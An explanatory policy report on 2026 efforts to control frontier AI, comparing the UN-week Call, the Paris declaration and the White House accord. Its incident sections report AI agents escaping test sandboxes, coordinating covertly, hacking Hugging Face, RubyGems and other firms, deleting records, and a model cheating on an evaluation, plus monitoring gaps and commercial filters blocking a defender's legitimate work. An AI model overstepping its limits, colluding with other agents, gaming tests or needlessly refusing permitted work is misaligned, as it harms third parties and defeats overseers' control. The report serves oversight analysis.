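# Control of advanced AI: what heads of state and government have called for, and what adequate oversight would require

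## What the leaders asked for, and who declined

Controlling advanced AI means setting standards for the most capable AI systems, checking whether their developers meet them, and changing what the developers do when they fall short. In the autumn of 2026 heads of government addressed this in three documents, none of them legally binding. On 21 September leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed a short appeal to companies, governments and the United Nations. On 29 September six American companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Donald Trump, who a week earlier had rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris.

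All three concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Last year's frontier model may therefore no longer be one today. To make one, a company runs a training program that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Many developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and have no way to recall the copies.

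An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot might draft a payment order for someone to check, but an agent can log in and send it, so its mistakes take effect directly. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. Training a frontier model takes so many of these operations that it requires large data centres full of specialised chips, which is why some proposals for control start with the chips.

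### The Call of 21 September 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on the Monday of the UN General Assembly's opening week. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has fewer than 300 words before the signatures. The leaders begin by justifying the appeal on the grounds that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems (a reference to that summer's incidents), and that scientists and executives were warning that development might outrun anyone's ability to manage the risks. They then state that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, and that its development and use must respect international law, before making three demands.

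The leaders first ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols" that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with sufficient access to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is the strongest word in the Call. A test is mandatory when someone with authority requires it, yet the leaders ask companies to write the requirement into their own protocols and nowhere promise a law to impose it. The clause can be read generously as a hint of legislation to come, and Støre did say that getting the risk under control takes political action, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) report in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. Taken literally, though, it asks developers to bind themselves. It also focuses on the period just before deployment. If deployment means release to the public, a company could comply while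 its own staff worked for months with a model that no outsider had examined. The leaders also do not define "qualified" or "sufficient", so for now each developer can decide who may evaluate its models and how much access they get.

The second demand is that governments and regional organisations such as the European Union continue developing and coordinating common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation they trust. The signatories are partly addressing themselves here, and they could begin without anyone else's consent. The last item responds to a concern in the Call's opening lines that tighter oversight might widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A state without its own testing institute has to rely on others to judge whether a model is safe.

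The Call gives UN member states the largest task, but in the weakest terms. They are to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution, which would set standards, enable verification (checking by one party that another keeps its commitments) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (stated levels of ability that trigger a response). A state that explored the idea and then dropped it would still have complied with the Call. The institution would have no power to forbid or halt anything. Stubb himself went further in the Finnish announcement of the initiative, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he urged UN members to act so that such bodies are created.

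Norwegian readers got an even sterner version. In the news-agency summary that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduce, the institution summons states that cross the limits, as if to hold them to account. In the English text, states in general meet when capabilities cross a threshold. An appeal this short leaves room for such errors, and anyone who cites it in support of a strong international regulator should check the English text.

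The Call does not mention licences for developers, monitoring of compute, or a power to withdraw a dangerous model, all of which others urge. It also gives no dates, and no numbers for any threshold.

### Who signed it

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, but published counts of the countries they represented differ. The official Finnish count is 22 leaders from 20 countries, which matches the list of signatories, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wrote of 22 countries, apparently counting each signature as a separate country. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission.

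Eleven of the twenty are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. Other leaders can still endorse the text.

Which countries did not sign matters more than how many did. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the AI powers that had not signed by 22 September. The first demand falls chiefly on companies in those countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based in the United States, whose government is best placed to make a test mandatory for them.

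France's president, Emmanuel Macron, did not sign the Call, but Aguirre notes that he pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign either, but said that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham's plan has one advantage over an open letter. The United States, China and India, whose governments are also missing from the Call, all belong to the G20 and would be present at the talks, though they might not agree to anything.

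In his farewell address to the General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, which makes the speed of development itself a matter of policy. According to the Finnish announcement, he also counts uncontrolled AI among three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. Of the Call's two initiators, Støre wants the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, while Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and chose cooperation. The Call's three demands contain nothing on speed, which may have made it easier for twenty governments to sign.

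### The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026

Macron hosted the next round at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty leaders, executives and researchers took part in person or by video. The Élysée titles the resulting text *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands titles it *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This report uses "Paris declaration" to distinguish it from the September Call, which its signatories cite as part of the groundwork. The declaration is much longer than the Call, in which governments told companies what they ought to do, and companies also signed it and made promises of their own.

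The signatories make three commitments. The first is that policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to two kinds of danger. One is misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other comes from the models themselves, as they grow more autonomous or prove misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). At the extreme, this could lead to a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and nobody can readily stop or correct it. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. This promise is concrete but has a large exception, because the declaration does not settle who decides what is sensitive, and findings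 about a model's dangerous abilities are the most likely to qualify.

The second commitment, on responsibility, contains both the firmest sentence in the declaration and the most heavily qualified one. The firmest is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. It covers the whole life of a model and includes oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. The promise has force only in countries where such standards exist.

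The qualified sentence deals with independent evaluation, which the leaders had paired with the word "mandatory" in September. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The two qualifications suggest hard bargaining, and a developer that lets no new evaluator in could cite either one in its defence. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the firm sentence a few lines earlier, which attaches no conditions to independent evaluation.

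The companies went further on shutdown than anyone had asked in September. They commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down the operation of their models, including during training and internal use, which the Call could leave out because it focuses on the time before deployment. But the commitment is limited to what is "within their control". A company can switch off the computers it runs or rents, but not a stolen copy of a model or a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's machine. The companies acknowledge a related risk from abliteration, which means editing a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, but they make no specific promise about it.

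Governments promise less on liability. They recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, both to protect the people affected and to give companies legal certainty. These purposes can conflict. A statute that capped what a developer has to pay would give it more certainty, but could leave some of the people harmed without full compensation.

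The third commitment, to share information, report incidents and warn early, is mostly tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is weaker than even the Call, whose signatories asked outright for shared reporting of serious incidents. Policymakers do firmly promise to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

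The declaration's signatories do not ask for mandatory testing before release or mention an international institution, two of the Call's main ideas. The word "verification" appears once, in a list of subjects on which they think results are urgent. The table compares the two texts.

| Text | Who is to act | What they are to do | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | AI companies | Test models before release; admit independent evaluators | "Mandatory", but no company signed and no law backs it |
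| Call | Governments, regional organisations | Coordinate standards; share reports of serious incidents; widen access to evaluation | A request, with no date |
| Call | UN member states | Consider an international institution | "Explore" |
| Paris declaration | All signatories | Build a common evaluation framework; publish non-sensitive findings | A commitment, with no date |
| Paris declaration | All signatories | Ensure compliance with national safety standards | "Strict", where such standards exist |
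| Paris declaration | Developers | Disclose capabilities and known risks; be able to shut models down | A commitment; shutdown only "within their control" |
| Paris declaration | Developers | Support independent evaluation | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Paris declaration | Governments | Offer safe channels for whistleblowers | A commitment, with no date |

Reports differ on who signed in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. Both lists include the other six governments and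 the same nine companies, so those signatures can be counted safely. The three disputed governments probably signed too, because a signatory state's own list is better evidence than a news report. Whether Sakana AI signed remains in doubt.

On the Dutch list, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, three of the six powers that had stayed away from the Call in September, signed in Paris. Only five of the Call's twenty countries signed the Paris declaration (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). Neither list of Paris signatories includes Germany, Spain, Singapore, Australia or the European Commission. Twenty-four countries appear on at least one of the two texts. China, India and the United States appear on neither, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions. Among absent companies, Stanciuc singles out Google and Meta.

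### The American refusal and the White House accord

The American government did sign the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement on frontier AI, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories, which included India but not China, agreed that severe risks could arise if frontier AI gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons.

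Trump objects to international rules as such, for reasons partly about the technology and partly about national advantage. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, has vowed not to "stifle" it, and increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On that view, an international body with a say over American developers would let rivals slow down the country in the lead. Trump also believes that the companies can police themselves, and the accord of 29 September puts that belief into practice.

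Reports differ on the accord's name. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The first name can mislead, because "superintelligence" in AI research usually means a system far more capable than people. Trump prefers the term as a name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The accord therefore deals with the frontier models that companies are training and deploying now. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it.

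It consists of a single page and a sheet of signatures. Under its terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems or otherwise gaining unintended access. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them. The six also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

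The companies settled the dates later, in early December, with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards against which they would presumably audit. Each company sets its own standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

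Everything in the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It briefly mentions laws or regulations that might one day codify the same measures, and the participants interpreted this differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety and, in Basu's account, treated the matter as largely settled.

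The case for the accord is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have joined it, and none of them is on either list of Paris signatories. Its promise of an external auditor omits the words "where appropriate", which weaken the corresponding promise in the Paris declaration. Within ten weeks of the signing there were also deadlines, which neither international text has. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) regards the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions of frontier AI governance open.

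Under the accord, when an auditor finds something wrong, the finding goes to a committee of the company's own board. No public authority has a duty to act on it or a stated right to see it, so much depends on whether executives heed bad news from their own staff. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee might have escalated those warnings, but the accord provides for no one else to step in if they receive such warnings and do nothing.

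### Objections to the Call and the Paris declaration

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank that wants to halt the race to build ever more capable systems, warmly welcomed the Call but wanted governments to go further. In Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director described the leaders' proposal for an international institution, and an offer by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to accept on-site inspectors, as "excellent first steps". He said countries should also press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work, until research has made it safe. He wanted them to fund technology that can verify from the hardware what AI chips are doing, since a deal between the United States and China would need it. He also said governments must not shield the companies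 from liability. That last demand is directly relevant to the Paris text of six weeks later, in which governments say they want "legal certainty" for AI companies but don't say whether that means holding them liable or shielding them.

Aguirre, who heads the same institute, had asked for tougher measures a few days before, in response to the UN week as a whole. He wants companies to obtain licences before developing a system and again before releasing it, executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm, and the most dangerous lines of development to halt. He also wants every country to bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. This last idea deserves more attention than it has had, because it does not depend on the US government. Germany or Australia cannot license a laboratory in California, but either can set the terms for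 selling that laboratory's products in its own market. The Call's signatories, who include the European Commission and several rich economies, said nothing about using that power.

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits to risk. In the text, the developers promise to be able to shut a model down, but neither they nor the governments name a level of danger at which anyone must do so. Each company sets its own limit, so a company with a high limit can keep its promise while running a model that another would have shut down.

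Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that on the day of the launch, an NRK interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. "Well, you may ask," he replied, in translation, adding that Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic, political and cooperative means it had. He argued that there was no other solution when frontier research was concentrated in a few companies in a few countries and the consequences were global. His answer is candid and fairly describes the position of a small state that hosts none of those companies. It also shows the weakness of the Call, because the president of the country where most of those companies are based has refused to take part.

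## What control means, and what would make it adequate

The leaders who signed the Call insisted on human "control" of AI but did not define the word. In everyday use it can mean anything from being able to switch a system off to having some influence over an industry, so two governments can agree to control frontier AI and mean quite different things.

Research on regulation offers a stricter definition of control. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin compared how British authorities deal with hazards as different as dangerous dogs and pesticide residues in drinking water. They took from cybernetics (the study of self-correcting systems) the idea that a control system does three jobs: it sets standards that separate acceptable states from unacceptable ones, gathers information about the actual state, and changes behaviour when that state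 falls short. A thermostat does these jobs with a dial, a thermometer and a switch on the boiler. If any one of these parts breaks, the thermostat no longer controls the temperature, even if the other two still work.

Control of AI requires rules for developers and their models, inspectors to check compliance, and the power to order changes. Strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. An agency has no control if it has detailed rules but no inspectors, or if its inspectors find every fault but it cannot order developers to fix them.

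An agency can do all three jobs and still fail to prevent a disaster, so adequate control has to meet two further conditions, reach and speed. Reach means that the three parts apply to every developer whose models could do serious harm. If the agency's powers cover four developers out of five, the fifth can build what the others may not. Speed means that the three parts work before the harm occurs. An agency that needs a year to respond would be too late to prevent harm that unfolds over a weekend.

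The leaders' text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, implies that control must reach across borders and act in time. Common standards would achieve little if a developer could avoid them by moving to another country, and a demand for tests before deployment sets a deadline for oversight. A regulator may be fast enough for one generation of models and too slow for the next.

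Arguably, hardly any real regulator would pass this test, but how much that matters depends on the harm. Tax authorities miss a good deal of evasion, and nobody concludes that taxation is out of control. Late and patchy control is tolerable where money can repair the damage and the prospect of a penalty deters most people, but not where one failure could kill a great many people or be irreversible. The signatories in Paris named dangers of that second sort, including biological weapons and loss of control. Even then, someone has to judge which developers matter, and the list is growing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the agents that escaped from the company's own tests in July.

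### Five things to control

People who call for control of AI may want to control a model's behaviour, its developer, its inputs, its spread or the pace of development. Controlling one of these does not ensure control of the others.

Control of behaviour is mostly engineering. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, give it standing instructions, filter what goes in and comes out, and monitor what it does. Regulators control developers through duties, audits and penalties, but a company can obey every rule that applies to it and still train a model that does things nobody wanted. Control of inputs covers chips, data centres and electricity. Control of spread concerns who holds the weights, so it covers both protecting them from theft and deciding whether to publish them. A developer may control the behaviour of its own models well and still have a copy stolen.

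Whoever controls the pace of AI development determines how much time everyone else has to test a model, write rules for it and repair the systems it might attack. AI companies often say they cannot control the pace because each has to keep up with its rivals. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected that excuse before the Security Council on 23 September, calling the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI had by then shown that a company can slow itself down. After the July escape, it paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But OpenAI itself decided to pause and set the conditions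 for resuming, so no outsider could have prolonged the pause.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics argued that a soldier's presence somewhere in the process was not enough. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If the facts change in a way that would make those people want it to stop, it should stop. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

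Neither condition requires someone to approve each step. Suppose a guard has to press a button to open a gate, and he presses it whenever a green lamp lights up. He is "in the loop" every time but controls nothing, because the lamp is his only information and he has no standard for refusing. A system that runs unattended can be under better control than the gate, provided it reliably stops where its designers would want it to. This matters for AI agents, which can take thousands of actions in a few days. A person who had to approve each action would either bring the work to a standstill or end up approving them as automatically as the guard does.

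### The escape from OpenAI's tests

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The most important was an internal research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI ran the models as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had not given the agents access to the open internet, and it intended agents on different tasks to work separately.

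There were warnings well before the break-in. During training runs in May, agents began leaving each other notes on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity caused a complete outage of the service. Security staff took it offline, revoked the agents' access and repaired it, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July.

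By the next day agents were back on the internet, with a new message board. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

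Hugging Face later reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 actions over five days (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). The research institute METR reviewed the case with the firm Redwood Research. METR counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

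The agents did modest damage given how much access they had. The only customer content Hugging Face found they had opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. The agents also didn't improve their scores. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going for days to satisfy a further check they had read about in the published version of the test. OpenAI's version did not contain that check.

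Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI tools, removed the agents' access, informed the police and went public on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it does not yet know which model was behind the attack. When its staff asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the attack logs, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. The filters, a control on behaviour, had hindered the victim, and a strict control on spread would have removed the open-weight model it used instead. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

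On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the attack, and OpenAI announced the link the next day. Staff began stopping the tests as soon as they understood the alarm, but they did not finish shutting down the research model's family and locking away the weights until 23 July. On 29 July they found one more version still running.

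By the definition, OpenAI had a standard for its agents, which was to stay inside the sandbox, but no comparably clear standard for when staff must end a test after a breach. It has since written one, under which responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Information was the weakest part of OpenAI's control. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. What staff learned in May and June never reached anyone who both understood it and was willing to stop the tests. OpenAI could change the agents' behaviour all along because it owned the computers, but it didn't do so until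 eight days after the first command ran on a Hugging Face server, which was far too slow for agents that had needed half a day.

OpenAI says that companies must keep their systems under "meaningful human control", but its own agents failed the tracking condition. One of them recognised that it should not touch a real company's systems and held back. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead, although no human had given approval. Some agents refused to take part. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face also told Fortune that the agent issued destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulations.

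OpenAI's choices also affected how far the agents respected limits. Their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company also found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

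There was almost no outside control. A rule requiring testing before release would not have prevented the harm, which came from a test of a model that OpenAI was not going to release. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the American computer crime statute. OpenAI itself commissioned METR and Redwood Research and, as Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August, asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May and the alarm of 27 June, the two moments when staff could have decided to stop what followed. OpenAI did, however, publish those dates itself.

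### RubyGems, Anthropic, Meta and Google

An earlier episode shows how long information can be missing. On 11 and 12 May AI agents flooded RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language, with more than 2,000 packages, and it closed to new users for four days. Nobody at RubyGems knew who was responsible. Four months later Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had also tried to steal users' access keys, though they could not tell whether the agents had succeeded. They had only the public packages to examine, and their evidence was circumstantial. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI then confirmed its agents were involved.

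OpenAI calls the agents' tasks benign, which is troubling. Many of the packages were fetching publicly available council documents, so an explanation that applies only to hacking tests does not fit. According to the three researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, argues that either the company still could not find the attack in its own records, or it knew and kept quiet. The second possibility is harder to dismiss because Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters had written about it, and that employees had known for weeks.

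In its first search for such cases after the Hugging Face affair, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it added a fourth, from January, which that search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's environment gave it access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records there.

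All three parts of control were deficient. The standard was incomplete because the instructions never specified which systems Claude could attack. Anthropic did not know that the exercises were online, and the January case went undiscovered until August. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough to intervene, but Anthropic did not yet have the live monitors it now credits with reliably catching such behaviour. A different type of monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 case.

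Anthropic's follow-up experiments amount to a test of tracking. Its researchers reran the models from midway through the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5 responded little to stronger signs that the target was real, and stopped only when given unmistakable proof. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, though Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

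The company also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly. A developer's early account of its own accident can be wrong even when given in good faith.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar events, reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). In both cases, restraint was the part of control that plainly failed, because a model being tested got into other companies' systems. Four of the six companies that signed the White House accord have therefore had the same kind of accident within a year, which makes it hard to blame one careless laboratory. Government tests have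 gone wrong too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Control by whom

A system could meet every condition so far and still serve the wrong people. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raises this problem. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to security. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear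 the case in October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The company signed the White House accord four days after the ruling.

The majority's reasoning bears on everything in the Paris declaration about shutdown. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A safety regulator would want a developer to be able to restrict or correct its model after delivery, but a defence ministry may see that ability as a private company's hold over the ministry's equipment. Both views are reasonable, and a law that requires developers to keep this ability will have to deal with the conflict.

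Critics of state control argue more broadly that a government with the power to inspect and stop AI developers can use that power for its own ends, and that it also wants to buy the models for war and policing. It could threaten a company with a safety order to obtain a model without limits, or favour a rival that asks fewer questions about how its models will be used. The danger grows as AI agents take over official work, because the government then needs fewer soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse an unlawful order. Critics can cite an August ruling by a federal court in California, which found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

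Defenders of public control reply that when the state stays out, power over AI remains with a few executives whom nobody elected. Anthropic's two limits were its own policy, which its management could drop and competitors need not adopt. A statute could impose the same limits on every supplier and on the government. The state can also divide its power, so that one agency judges safety, another buys weapons, and a company can challenge either in court.

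The reply is the stronger argument in principle, but it depends on institutions that the dispute has shown to be shaky. One court protected the company and another sided with the Pentagon, and in mid-November the appeals ruling still stood. The worry is therefore a reason to bind the controllers too, not to give up on control. It also means that reach has to include governments' own use of AI. The international law that the leaders invoked applies to states as much as to companies, yet none of their three demands limits that use. A standard that covers every private developer but exempts the models a defence ministry runs would leave out some of the most dangerous uses.

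## Testing before release and independent evaluation

The leaders' first demand would give the public more information about frontier models. Tests before deployment show what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and outside evaluators give people a reason to believe the results. These measures make a difference only if someone has decided beforehand which results are unacceptable and has the power to act on them.

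### How an evaluation works

Evaluators begin by choosing a harm specific enough to test, such as "helps an amateur make a known pathogen" rather than "dangerous in biology". Because they can't let a model attempt the actual harm, they build tasks that stand for it, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice network. How well a task represents the harm is a matter of judgement, since a model might answer every written question about a pathogen and still be little use to someone working in a laboratory.

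They then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step researchers call elicitation, by giving it tools, clear instructions, time and repeated attempts, and often by switching off its safeguards. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look safe. Finally, they compare the result with a capability threshold, and the developer usually decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

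METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, followed these steps but had trouble with the measurement. The harm was a loss of control caused by AI that fully automates AI research. As the stand-in, METR used a set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) had access to the finished model and to a version without guardrails. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

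The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the estimated time horizon was about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR trusted none of these numbers, but still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable, but it relied more on the trend and OpenAI's figures than on the test.

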